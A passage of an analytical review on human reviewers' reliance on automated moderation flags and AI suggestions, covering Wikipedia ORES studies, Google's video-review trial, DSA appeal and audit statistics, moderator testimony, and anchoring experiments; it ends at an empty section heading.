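TeBlunthuis and colleagues interpret the fall in the share of reverts that are undone as evidence that flags lower the false positive rate, which they define as the share of harmless edits that moderators revert. But they measured the share of reverts that someone undoes, and flags greatly increase the number of reverts. By the figures above, undone reverts rise from 10 to 14 per 1,000 edits, while there are about as many harmless edits just above the threshold as just below it. If undone reverts are a fair sample of wrong ones, flags therefore make a harmless edit just above the threshold over a third more likely to be reverted, even if the average revert becomes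 slightly more accurate.

### Registered and unregistered editors

Wikipedia allows people to edit without an account, and the list of recent changes showed their IP addresses in place of usernames. Moderators have long associated such editors with vandalism. The philosopher Paul de Laat argues that moderators rely too much on whether an editor is registered and treat harmless unregistered editors unfairly, which TeBlunthuis and colleagues call "overprofiling". A flag could worsen overprofiling by adding to moderators' suspicion, or reduce it by drawing their attention to bad edits from people they usually trust.

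At the two lower thresholds, the flags narrowed the gap. The modelled chances of a revert were:

| | Yellow: below → above | Orange: below → above |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered editors | 13.5% → 19.2% | 33.5% → 50.2% |
| Registered editors | 4.6% → 14.3% | 15.5% → 44.5% |
| Gap in percentage points | 8.9 → 4.9 | 18.0 → 5.7 |

At the yellow threshold, a registered editor with a flag was about as likely to be reverted as an unregistered editor without one. The gap between the two groups narrowed because moderators reverted registered editors far more often than before, though they also reverted unregistered editors more often. At the red threshold, the flag had a slightly stronger effect on unregistered editors, though bots may have contributed to that.

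TeBlunthuis attributes the result to moderators' attention. They already examine many edits by unregistered editors, so a flag adds little there, but it draws their attention to damage by registered editors that they would otherwise miss. This explanation is plausible and fits the low share of undone reverts. But flags could also produce the same pattern by changing moderators' judgment, if moderators normally give registered editors the benefit of the doubt but stop doing so when an edit is flagged.

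The classifier, ORES, was itself biased against unregistered editors, even though its developers had tried to prevent this by hiding editors' identities from the volunteers who labelled the training edits. Halfaker and Geiger show that ORES gave one edit a 6.1% probability of being damaging when they set the editor's status to registered, and 8.8% when they set it to unregistered. An earlier version of the model rated nearly every edit by an unregistered editor as damaging.

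TeBlunthuis and colleagues confirmed that ORES tended to overestimate the damage done by unregistered editors. At the same score, unregistered editors' edits were therefore less harmful on average than those of registered editors, so treating both groups equally would still have been too harsh on unregistered editors. The flags brought moderators closer to equal treatment, but moderators still reverted unregistered editors more often.

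A yellow flag had the opposite effect on the gap in revert rates between registered editors with and without a user page, widening it from less than 2 percentage points to nearly 11. The flag raised the chance of a revert from 5.6% to 18.1% for editors without a user page, but only from 4.0% to 7.4% for those with one. Most committed editors create a user page early on, and the list shows a red link for anyone who hasn't, which marks them as a likely newcomer. The researchers detected no difference at the higher thresholds, but they had little chance of finding one there. Of about 394,000 edits near the red threshold, only 687 came from registered editors with a user page.

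TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that moderators may not have been overprofiling people without user pages, and the similar revert rates below the threshold support this. That suggestion doesn't explain why the flag then affected newcomers so much more. Perhaps a moderator who opens a flagged edit forgives it when an established editor made it. A flag might then replace a missing account as a reason for suspicion while adding to the suspicion raised by a missing user page. The groups also differ in ways the researchers could not control, since nobody assigned accounts or user pages at random.

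### A follow-up with much smaller effects

Wang and Zhu applied the same design to about 4 million edits from 2019 and 2020, in 17 language editions that used all three flags. They too found that flags increased reverts at every threshold, and they present this as support for the earlier study. The sizes are very different:

| Factor by which the flag multiplies the odds of a revert | TeBlunthuis and colleagues | Wang and Zhu |
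|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 3.4 | 1.02 |
| Orange | 2.7 | 1.03 |
| Red | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Wang and Zhu's red flag raised the chance of a revert by about 3 percentage points, and their overall yellow and orange effects were close to zero. The two teams used different editions and sampling methods. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also concentrated on the period just after each edition adopted the tool, when moderators may have been more curious about it. None of these differences obviously explains why the yellow flag had the largest effect in TeBlunthuis and colleagues' study but almost none in Wang and Zhu's. The large yellow effect is also surprising because RCFilters shows only orange and red flags by default, so moderators see yellow ones only if they switch them on. Together, the two studies are good evidence that flags increase reverts, but they don't reliably establish the size of the increase.

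The effects that Wang and Zhu averaged differ greatly between communities. In editions with fewer than 100,000 new edits a month, a yellow flag multiplied the odds of a revert by about 3.5, but raised the chance of one by only 2.4 percentage points because reverts were rare. In medium and large editions it had practically no effect. The red flag raised the chance of a revert by about 3.6 percentage points in editions with more than 500,000 edits a month, but the researchers detected no effect in small ones. They conclude that moderators in large communities use the tool to remove the worst edits quickly, while those in small communities check anything that might be damaging.

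The result for small communities needs some caution. In these communities, among edits just below the yellow threshold, those with higher scores were less likely to be reverted, which is the opposite of what a working classifier should produce. Fitting a line that slopes downwards to the threshold makes the modelled jump larger, so this estimate depends heavily on the choice of a straight line.

Wang and Zhu compared articles by how many people had edited them in the month around the edit. Yellow and orange flags had their clearest effects on the third of edits made to articles with the fewest editors. Yellow flags, for example, raised the revert rate by about half a percentage point there and had no detectable effect elsewhere. This again suggests that flags work by drawing attention to edits. Regular contributors to a busy article will probably notice a bad edit without help, but on a quiet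 article the flag may be the only reason anyone looks. Red flags increased reverts on both busy and quiet articles.

The follow-up only partly supports the earlier finding about unregistered editors. Yellow flags again affected registered editors more, but Wang and Zhu detected no such difference for orange or red flags. They note that about 95% of the edits near the red threshold came from unregistered editors, so a red flag rarely exposes anyone else. Yellow flags reduced the disparity in editions with small communities, increased it in medium ones and made no detectable difference in large ones. A platform could not safely assume from either study that flags would make its moderators fairer.

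### What has replaced ORES

Wikipedia's flags still exist, but the system behind them has changed. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Help migrate WikiLoop* describes the move from ORES to Lift Wing, a newer service that can still run the old models and also offers new ones called Revert Risk. In 2025, engineers added Revert Risk filters to Recent Changes on about 20 more wikis, with thresholds calculated for each, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Epic] Recent Changes ORES Enabled Revert Risk Powered Filters Rollout Plan*. Another Phabricator entry records an outage in February 2026 that stopped the filters from working, so moderators evidently still had them.

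The new models estimate whether somebody will revert an edit, not whether the edit is damaging. A model trained on past reverts can also learn the effects of earlier flags, the same feedback loop that arises when Meta trains on its reviewers' decisions. The old "damaging" models had some protection against this loop because they learned partly from volunteers who judged each edit without seeing its author.

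The two Wikipedia studies still appear to be the only ones of their kind, and no published work has applied their design to the Revert Risk flags. A planned expansion to more than 150 further Wikipedias could provide new evidence, but Wikimedia Phabricator's *WE 1.3.4 Roll out Revert Risk Filters to Wikis* proposes comparing how many edits moderators patrol with and without a new dashboard. More patrolling would be a sign of greater attention, but it would not show whether moderators judged the flagged edits correctly. The February outage might be more useful. Wang and Zhu note that earlier researchers used breakdowns of a Wikipedia bot to show that it sped up the removal of bad edits, and the same approach could show what moderators miss when their flags disappear.

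## How often do working reviewers reject the machine's suggestion?

There is less evidence on paid reviewers than on Wikipedia's volunteers. Google appears to be the only company that has published how often its reviewers reject a machine's suggestions. Deodhar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews*, tested two ways of showing suggestions to 400 of Google's regular video reviewers and judged the results against the decisions of 150 more experienced reviewers.

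### Google's video trial

The reviewers had to find the parts of a video that broke a rule and label each with the exact policy, out of hundreds. They had limited time and often watched only part of a video, so they could miss a brief violation. The researchers trained a classifier on violations that earlier reviewers had marked. It scored every short stretch of a video for each policy, based on the pictures and sound.

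One interface showed these scores as line graphs along the video's timeline. A reviewer could jump to a peak to see what had caused it, but had no way to mark it as wrong. The graphs covered only seven common policies to avoid clutter.

The other interface also marked suggested segments on the timeline, each labelled with a policy, for the reviewer to accept or reject. The software turned scores into segments by applying a threshold for each of 18 policies. The researchers chose thresholds that would find as many violations as possible while keeping precision at 40% or more, so they accepted that up to six in ten segments could be wrong. The software then merged nearby segments, ranked them by score and by the severity of the suspected violation, and showed only the top few.

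One expert and two of the 400 generalists reviewed each video independently. The experts, who normally check the quality of other reviewers' work, had no productivity targets and could watch more of each video. The expert's decision on whether the video broke a rule served as the reference label.

| Relative change | Precision | Recall | Disagreement with the expert | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
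| Graphs instead of no suggestions, all videos | +9.8% | +1.4% | not given | 3,456 |
| Segments added to graphs, all videos | +10.0% | +5.6% | not given | 2,914 |
| Graphs instead of no suggestions, videos with suggestions | +4.2% | +3.6% | −15.7% | 3,319 |
| Segments added to graphs, videos with suggestions | +7.0% | +14.3% | −32.3% | 682 |

The changes are relative, so a 10% gain would raise precision from 60% to 66%. Deodhar and colleagues give neither the starting values nor margins of error, and some of the gains may rest on very few videos. Violations are rare in ordinary traffic. If 2% of the 3,456 videos broke a rule, there were about 69 violations, and a 1.4% gain in recall would mean catching about one more. The suggested segments also covered more policies than the graphs did, which explains part of their advantage. For violence, going from two policies to nine raised recall by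 35%.

With the graphs, reviewers spent 14% less time on rule-breaking videos longer than 10 minutes and 20% less on those longer than 30. Adding the segments made reviews 3% longer, but reviewers marked 24% more segments per video.

### What a 35% acceptance rate means

Reviewers accepted 35% of the suggested segments. That is close to the 40% precision Deodhar and colleagues had tuned for, which they take as a sign that reviewers were checking the suggestions. Reviewers can't have copied more than 35% of the suggestions without checking them, because every copied suggestion counts as accepted.

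The match between the two percentages is weaker evidence than it looks, because very different reviewers could produce it. Suppose that exactly 400 of 1,000 suggested segments are right:

| Reviewers who | Right segments accepted | Wrong segments accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch every wrong segment | 350 | 0 | 350 |
| Make some errors of both kinds | 275 | 75 | 350 |
| Accept 35% at random | 140 | 210 | 350 |

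Distinguishing these reviewers would require separate acceptance rates for right and wrong suggestions, which Deodhar and colleagues do not report. They could probably have calculated these rates, because an expert had reviewed every video.

The precision of the segments that reviewers saw may not have been 40%, which was the minimum the researchers set during tuning. Showing only the top-ranked segments should raise precision, while new kinds of video could lower it. If 55% of the displayed segments were right and reviewers accepted 35%, they must have turned down at least 200 correct suggestions of every 1,000 shown, which would be underreliance. The researchers also don't explain how they counted segments that reviewers ignored. If they counted them as not accepted, haste would lower the acceptance rate, whereas it raises agreement when the label is pre-filled.

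The final decisions are better evidence that reviewers checked the suggestions. If reviewers had accepted wrong segments without looking, they would have taken action against more innocent videos and their precision would have fallen, but it rose. This argument depends on the experts' independence, however, and Deodhar and colleagues don't make clear whether the experts saw the same suggestions. They write only that experts look beyond the hints. If both groups saw the suggestions, a shared tendency to follow them would also have reduced disagreement and raised the measured precision and recall.

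Deodhar and colleagues worry that automation bias might lead reviewers to overlook violations that the classifier had missed, or to accept suggestions without verifying them, but they report little evidence of either. They point out that 56% of the segments reviewers submitted did not overlap with any suggestion, so reviewers were clearly still searching for themselves. It is less clear whether they searched as hard as before. If the published figures all describe the same videos, reviewers marked 124 segments with suggestions for every 100 they marked with the graphs alone, and about 69 of those 124 lay outside the suggestions. The drop from 100 to 69 may only mean that the suggestions covered violations reviewers would have marked anyway, but it could also include some violations they missed because they had stopped looking for them.

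The researchers propose making reviewers watch some of the suggested segments, to keep them from accepting suggestions without checking them. This implies that reviewers in the trial could accept a segment without playing it.

Google also retrained its classifier on the reviewers' labels, which created the same risk of a feedback loop as at Meta. Over three months, a combined measure of precision and recall rose by 5% to 9% in three policy areas. The researchers at least tested this improvement on labels that reviewers had made without seeing suggested segments.

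### The figure that platforms leave out

No large social media platform appears to publish a comparable rate for its queues. The European Commission lists the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation among the things platforms must disclose under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), but the Act does not require them to report how often reviewers reject a flag.

The DSA's public database can't show how often reviewers reject automated flags. Platforms file a "statement of reasons" there each time they restrict a post or an account. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million statements that eight platforms filed for the second half of 2025. But a flag that a reviewer rejects leads to no restriction, so it doesn't appear in the database.

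The EU's DSA Transparency Database does not reliably show which restrictions involved a person. In each statement, the platform reports whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram marked none of their decisions as fully automated, although both describe extensive automation in their periodic reports. X marked nearly all its decisions as manual, although it acted on posts almost as soon as they appeared.

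Human reviewers see few of the posts that platforms remove. Drecksler (2026) reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and that no person reviewed 94.1% of those removals. A reviewer could therefore have objected to at most about 6 million of them. This figure also excludes flagged videos that reviewers looked at and left up.

A case from the Oversight Board shows the same omission on a smaller scale. A nudity classifier had removed an Instagram post from Brazil that showed symptoms of breast cancer, although Meta's rules allow such images. Meta then improved the software's ability to recognise the context. According to the Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, the change helped send 2,500 more posts to human review during 30 days in early 2023, all of which the software would previously have removed. The Board doesn't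 report how many of them the reviewers left up, which would have given a rejection rate for the kind of post that people ought to judge better than the classifier.

Meta probably has many figures on how often its reviewers disagree with its automated tools. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), the company tests each new automated tool before launch by recording what it would have done, without letting it act, and asking reviewers to assess those decisions. Meta also audits random samples of decisions by both algorithms and reviewers.

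### Reversals on appeal

Platforms publish reversals on appeal and the results of some audits, but these measure different things. Suppose a platform's software removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Users appeal 100 of the removals, including 50 of the wrongful ones, and reviewers restore 40 posts. The platform can then report that it reversed 40% of appealed removals or 4% of all automated removals, while a perfect audit would find that 10% of the removals were wrong. None of these percentages shows how often a reviewer would have rejected the software's verdict before the removal.

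The published rates span a similar range. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard uses the platforms' EU reports for the second half of 2025 to calculate that very large services reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million user complaints with a disclosed outcome. The rate was 46.2% for TikTok, 11.8% for Snapchat and 9.6% for YouTube. The total includes shopping services, some of which had rates over 90%. In *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, Pingen (2026) reports that platforms overturned about 30% of 165 million contested decisions over the DSA's first two years.

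These rates are high, but they cover only removals that people complained about. People whose posts were innocent have more reason to complain than people who knowingly broke a rule, so contested removals should include a higher share of errors than removals in general. Many people with a good case never complain. The totals also mix decisions by software with decisions by reviewers, so they can't show how often a person corrected a machine.

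Even a successful appeal may not involve much human judgment. The DSA requires qualified staff to supervise complaint decisions and bans fully automated ones, but a platform can still use software for most of the assessment. Meta reports a median time of 0.9 hours to decide complaints from people whose posts or accounts it had restricted.

Meta's report for the first half of 2025 allows a rough comparison between software and people, because it gives both the automated share of removals and the outcome of complaints for each policy. On Facebook in the EU, Meta received about 2.25 million complaints about removed posts and restored 786,000 posts, or 35 for every 100 complaints. The figures for individual policies differ widely:

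| Reason for removal | Share of removals that were automated | Posts restored per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 27 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55 |
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 94 |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16 |

Of the policies that Meta lists separately, four had fewer than half of their removals automated, and Meta restored fewer than 25 posts per 100 complaints under each. Where software made more than 70% of the removals, Meta restored between 27 and 94 per 100. One explanation is that a reviewer can easily correct a classifier's blunder, such as mistaking a medical photograph for pornography, whereas a second look at an insult adds little to the first. Another possible explanation is that reviewers are more reluctant to overrule a colleague than a machine. The table can't establish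 which explanation is right, because the policies differ in too many other ways and some complaints concern removals from earlier periods.

Meta also publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of its automated actions that it later reverses. For January to June 2025 this was 4.1% across Facebook and Instagram, counting reversals up to the end of July. The rates for Facebook posts in individual EU languages were all higher, ranging from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7% and Spanish at 20.6%. The combined figure can be lower than all of these because it has a different denominator, which appears to include accounts as well as posts. Facebook's software closed 105 million accounts in the EU during those six months. The language figures are therefore a better measure of how often Facebook restores a post that its software removed.

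Meta cautions that some restored posts were not errors and that some posts removed in error are never restored. A low rate in Slovenian could mean that the classifier works well in that language, that few Slovenian speakers appeal, or that the reviewers of their appeals tend to uphold the classifier's decision.

Appeals can also reveal posts that Meta should have removed. People who had reported Facebook posts filed 1.94 million complaints about decisions to leave those posts up. Meta then removed about 190,000 posts, or roughly 10 for every 100 complaints.

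### Errors found by audit

An audit avoids the selection problem because the company draws the sample instead of relying on users to object. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 91% of Facebook's enforcement actions and 92% of Instagram's were correct at the end of the first half of 2026, so 8% or 9% of the posts that Meta acted on had broken no rule.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people relabel a sample of posts the company has acted on. Sometimes two people label the same post and a third settles any disagreement. The sample combines automated and human decisions, so it gives no error rate for either alone. Meta doesn't say whether the labellers can see the original decision. If they can, or if they know the sample contains only restricted posts, the precision figure may be too high.

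Meta's other figure is that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything people post. Because the denominator is so large, even a serious failure barely changes the rate. Meta acknowledged that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrong removals in the last quarter of 2025, but doubling a rate of 0.05%, for example, would raise it only to 0.1%.

For the second half of 2025, the EU required platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall for their automated systems in a standard format. Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures, which put precision at 96% for Facebook, 97% for Instagram, 97.6% for TikTok and 86% for YouTube's user videos. Facebook's figure is higher than the one for its enforcement as a whole, but this doesn't establish that people made most of the mistakes. The two figures cover different regions and periods, and reviewers tend to receive the posts that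 the software classified with low confidence.

The platforms may not be measuring the same quantities. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy but a recall of 0.15%, so its systems found fewer than two violations in every thousand. Accuracy can be high even when recall is this low, because a system that flags almost nothing is right about nearly every innocent video. Trujillo and colleagues advise against comparing platforms on such data without further checks.

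TikTok's reported accuracy can change with the measure used. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for its moderation systems in the first half of 2025, but its standardised report for the following six months gives 91.8%. The company has also publicised a figure of 97.6% for the later period, which Social Media Today quotes as the share of automated decisions "confirmed as correct" and which matches the precision in the EU report. In the quoted statement, TikTok doesn't say who confirmed the decisions or whether those people already knew the software's decision.

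An older internal figure is much worse. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, recall that documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen included an error rate for Meta's terrorism classifiers. Press reports in 2021 gave it as 77%, the share of the time that the algorithms wrongly deleted nonviolent content in Arabic. The denominator is unclear, but Meta can't have been deleting 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts, so the figure presumably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, a precision of 23%. A global average can hide an error rate this high in one language and policy area.

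### What reviewers say about their tools

Reviewers' estimates of how often the machine is wrong are closer to Google's rejection rate than to the platforms' accuracy figures. In September 2025 Bloomberg interviewed 13 professional moderators, and all but one said that their AI tools made the work harder (carried in The Star as *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*). One of them, a contractor with the pseudonym Kevin who screens TikTok videos from sub-Saharan Africa, estimated that the system fails up to 70% of the time. It had pointed to the fuel gauge on a dashboard when the violation was the speedometer reading of 200 km/h, and had identified a young child as a 17-year-old.

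Kevin corrects these errors and enters his own detailed labels, even though this takes time away from more urgent work. By contrast, Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a moderation contractor in Kazakhstan, said that the AI's suggestions don't match about 80% of the time and that her team doesn't even look at them.

Kevin and Kadenova's team might both show a high rejection rate in a platform's records, but Kevin is correcting the machine, while Kadenova's team ignores it and so loses the suggestions that are right, perhaps one in five. That may be sensible when checking a suggestion takes longer than judging the video. But a high rejection rate, like a high agreement rate, can come from people who have stopped reading the suggestions.

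Other moderators described correcting errors that had already reached users. Michael Nkoko, who used to work for a Meta contractor, said some of the AI's removals made no sense and that the resulting appeals added to his work while his daily quota stayed the same. A Nigerian moderator, whom the article calls Peter, reported slurs the software had missed and later saw it begin to recognise some of them.

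Such testimony is good evidence about working conditions, what the tools display, and mistakes that reviewers noticed, but poor evidence about how often the machine is wrong. The percentages come from memory, absurd mistakes are easier to remember than routine successes, and people who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to stress its failures. Above all, reviewers can't report deference they are unaware of. Someone who adopted a wrong suggestion because it seemed convincing will remember making a correct decision. The absence of stories about deference from the Bloomberg interviews is therefore weak evidence about how common it is.

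### Incentives to agree

Working conditions can make it easier for reviewers to agree with the machine, even when no one asks them to. For *Unveiling*, a union-supported inquiry, Gebrekidan (2026) interviewed 11 current and former TikTok workers in London. They described an early target of 1,000 videos a day, later changed to 172 an hour. That allows about 21 seconds for each video, and reviewers mostly watch at double speed. They also had to keep their accuracy above 90%, and a lower score meant lower pay.

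When two decisions on a video differ, a quality analyst settles the case. Julius, a former moderator whose name Gebrekidan changed, said such cases had also begun to count automatically towards a performance improvement plan. He called the plan a way of getting rid of people who score below 90% three times in a row. Workers often disputed the findings. Small differences in score mattered even to workers who were in no danger of dismissal, because a colleague who scored 0.2% higher might receive a bonus they did not.

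None of the workers Gebrekidan quotes describes being rewarded for agreeing with the machine or told to follow its labels. Nor do they say whether a machine's label can count as one of the two conflicting decisions. If it can, reviewers who reject a flag risk a dispute they could avoid by accepting it. The time limit adds to the pressure to agree, since agreeing is usually quicker than correcting. Kevin has another reason to leave errors alone, because he believes his corrections are training the system that will replace him.

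Whether an accuracy target discourages careless agreement depends on the classifier's precision. If about 40% of suggestions are right, as was intended for Google's, a reviewer who accepted everything would score around 40% and soon be noticed. If 95% of flags are right, that reviewer would score 95%, while the independent reviewers in the earlier worked example would score 89.5%. Under a 90% rule like TikTok's, the independent reviewers would miss the target and a colleague who approved every flag unread would meet it.

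## Do suggested verdicts and pre-filled labels pull reviewers' judgments?

Platform records can't show what reviewers would have decided without a suggestion, so the best evidence comes from experiments. Most of these tested lay people, and many used tasks other than moderation.

### Disputes between customers and merchants

On Dianping, a Chinese review site similar to Yelp, users vote on disputes between merchants and customers over bad reviews. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 people to judge 70 such disputes each, on a five-point scale from strong support for the merchant to strong support for the customer. Half of them also saw a suggested verdict with reasons, supposedly from an AI. The participants, like Dianping's voters, weren't working moderators. Nearly all of the participants had used such sites for more than two years.

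The experiment tests whether a suggestion makes people more or less susceptible to cues that favour the more powerful side. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, without AI, using the site's voting results and the reasons voters gave. Every suggested verdict matched the voters' decision, so none was wrong by that standard, and the experiment can't show whether people would catch a mistake.

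The researchers added one cue at a time to one side's statement, such as a threat or an appeal to the platform's rules. No participant saw more than one version of the same dispute. Several of the cues moved judgments towards the merchant, in some cases even when the customer was the one who used them. Participants explained that a merchant can carry out a threat, whereas a customer's threat is only an expression of anger. The table gives the size of each shift towards the merchant in standard deviations:

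| Cue added to a statement | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of punishment | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Offer of compensation | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Irrelevant extra text | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Technical language | 0.24 | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Appeal to rules | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Link to an outside source | 0.19 (not significant) | 0.31 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the suggestions reduced the biases in the first four rows and removed one of them, the bias towards technical language, entirely. They also conclude that the suggestions strengthened the bias towards rules and created a new one towards links.

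Most of these conclusions rest on comparing a result in one group with a result in the other, without testing the difference. When the researchers compared the groups directly, only the change for threats was statistically significant. The differences for rules and links could easily be due to chance. The result for threats is itself one of eleven comparisons, and if suggestions had no effect, there would be about a one in seven chance of at least one result that strong.

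The published figures imply that the link moved the average judgment by almost the same amount without suggestions (about 0.26 points) as with them (0.30 points). It became statistically significant with suggestions mainly because the shifts varied less from dispute to dispute, which can make a bias look new. This variation fell for all ten cues that the researchers tested, as one would expect if the suggestions limited how much people's judgments changed. The same verdict accompanied the original and the altered version of a dispute, so someone who simply copied it would give the same answer to both and show no bias. Reduced bias in this design may therefore be a sign of deference, although deferring here also meant agreeing with the site's voters.

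The wording of the reasons mattered too. When the suggestion criticised the losing side, participants supported the customer 9.5 percentage points more often in the altered disputes than in the originals. Reasons in favour of the winning side had no significant effect. In interviews, some participants described the suggestion as a reminder to compare the two sides' arguments. But one participant trusted a link more "given the verification by AI", although the link led nowhere and no AI had checked it.

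### When the suggested label is already marked

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how often people adopt suggested labels. They paid 410 crowdworkers to label quotes from recorded community conversations. The main set of 200 quotes came from discussions in New York about health and vaccination during the Covid-19 pandemic. Workers could apply any of 20 labels to a quote, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism", or none. The task resembles the part of moderation that requires matching an ambiguous passage to a long list of policies, though the workers weren't moderating content.

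One group worked without help. Other groups saw labels that the language model GPT-4 had chosen, either as a line of text below the quote or as highlighted options in the answer form. Five workers in each group labelled each quote. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the workers also applied:

| Workers who applied the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
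| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

On these averages, a majority of unaided workers would have left out 60% of GPT-4's labels, while a majority of those who saw the labels left out only 13% to 19%. Seeing the labels therefore seems to have led the majority to include more than two-thirds of those it would otherwise have left out.

Individual workers probably changed less than this, because a majority vote amplifies an influence they share, even though it cancels out mistakes they make independently. Suppose each worker has a 45% chance of applying a label without help and a 70% chance after seeing it suggested. The chance that at least three of five apply it then rises from 41% to 84%, an increase of 43 points, compared with 25 for each worker. Having several reviewers vote on the same post does little to protect a platform from the influence of a suggestion if they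 have all seen it.

Highlighting the labels in the form produced the highest rate of full agreement, 38%, but the format made little difference to simple-majority agreement. Schroeder and colleagues describe these labels as both "pre-highlighted" and "pre-filled", so it is unclear whether a label counted if the worker left it alone. For the text suggestions, the researchers also varied whether the heading said the tags came from AI. Workers found the suggestions about equally helpful either way.

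The suggestions didn't save time. Workers took an average of 54 seconds per quote without help, 78 seconds with text suggestions and 66 seconds with highlighted ones. Only the assisted groups had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain part of the increase. Assisted workers were more confident in their answers. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as unaided workers, with an overall failure rate of 11.6%.

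These results suggest that workers read each quote and then found the suggested label plausible enough to accept. If they had copied the suggestions blindly, they should have finished sooner, and some would have failed more checks. In signal detection terms, the workers would have had a lower criterion for the suggested labels rather than a high copying rate. Crowdworkers without a quota have time to check each item before accepting a label, but TikTok's reviewers in London, with about 21 seconds per video, may not.

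The suggestions also changed how common different motives appeared to be in the community. Without suggestions, the workers' majority labels identified four quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, making this the rarest motive of its kind. With text suggestions, they identified 19, and the motive tied for second most common.

Using the assisted labels as the reference made the model look far better. The researchers scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

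F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when measured against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 when measured against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same in both cases. For one label, about health education and support, its score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. When the researchers repeated the test with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model, that model's average F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

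None of this shows that the workers became less accurate, because the study had no expert reference labels and unaided workers often disagreed with one another. Someone choosing among 20 labels can also overlook one that fits, and a suggestion is then a useful reminder. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled over 10,000 texts in several languages, found that a language model caught some examples that human annotators had missed. Its researchers still hid the model's labels until annotators had made a first judgment, because Schroeder and colleagues, among others, had found anchoring.

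An experiment on a mock social network comes closer to moderation and includes suggestions known to be wrong. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people to report illegal posts and choose the provision of German criminal law that each post broke. For one group, an AI assistant had already highlighted a provision and given a short rationale. A second group saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted, and a third had no help. Each person in the assisted groups got correct help on one illegal post and deliberately wrong help on another.

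When the help was wrong, people shown a highlighted provision chose the right provision less often than people shown arguments on both sides. This difference can't be attributed entirely to the highlighting, because the second group also had more information. But people shown the highlighted provision, even with its rationale, did not write better explanations than people without help, and sometimes wrote worse ones. The participants acted as users reporting posts, so the result applies only indirectly to the reviewers who receive such reports.

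### Correcting an AI's figures

Beck and colleagues chose a task with objectively right answers, which makes mistakes easier to count. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States to check greenhouse-gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table of emissions and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel. Participants marked the figure as correct or incorrect. As in the Dianping experiment, there was no real AI, and the researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors.

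Each participant checked ten tables. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, and the researchers scored only the other seven, four of which were wrong. They called accepting a wrong figure undercorrection, which corresponds to overreliance, and rejecting a correct one overcorrection, which corresponds to underreliance.

Participants' success depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of figures with typos, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that were in the right place but broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. If each of these four kinds of error appeared once among the scored figures, participants accepted about a third of the wrong figures. They also seem to have rejected about a third of the right ones, mostly because of a single table that took specialist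 knowledge to interpret.

Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect. This group rejected fewer figures, both correct and incorrect ones, so undercorrection rose and overcorrection fell. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who could reject a figure without replacing it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. If extra work also made moderators reject fewer flags, it would lead to more wrongful removals and fewer missed violations.

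Attitudes to AI mattered more than anything the researchers varied. About 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions on AI and automation in a seemingly unrelated survey at least a week before the task. Those with less favourable views were more accurate because they let fewer errors through, although they also rejected more correct figures. The pattern held after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Participants who had not taken the survey performed about as well as those with favourable views, so sceptics may be rare among ordinary crowdworkers.

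However, the benefit of scepticism depends on how often the AI is wrong. In this experiment, more than half of the scored figures were wrong. Someone who rejected an extra 10% of all figures, right and wrong alike, would gain about 1 percentage point of accuracy. With a classifier that is right 95% of the time, the same habit would lower accuracy by 9 points. Hiring moderators who distrust AI would therefore help most where the classifier is poor.

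People who began with three wrong figures were no better at catching later errors than people who began with three right ones. This seems to contradict research on algorithm aversion, in which people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it fail. But participants could only learn from the early errors they noticed, and three examples are very few. Moderators who use the same classifier for months have far more time to form an opinion of it, like the team in Kazakhstan that no longer looks at its AI's suggestions.

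A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference either. The bonus was only £0.75, and Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been doing their best.

Everyone saw a suggested figure, so the experiment can't show how many of the accepted errors were due to deference. This problem affects the 31% detection rate but not the comparisons between groups.

### Does expertise protect reviewers?

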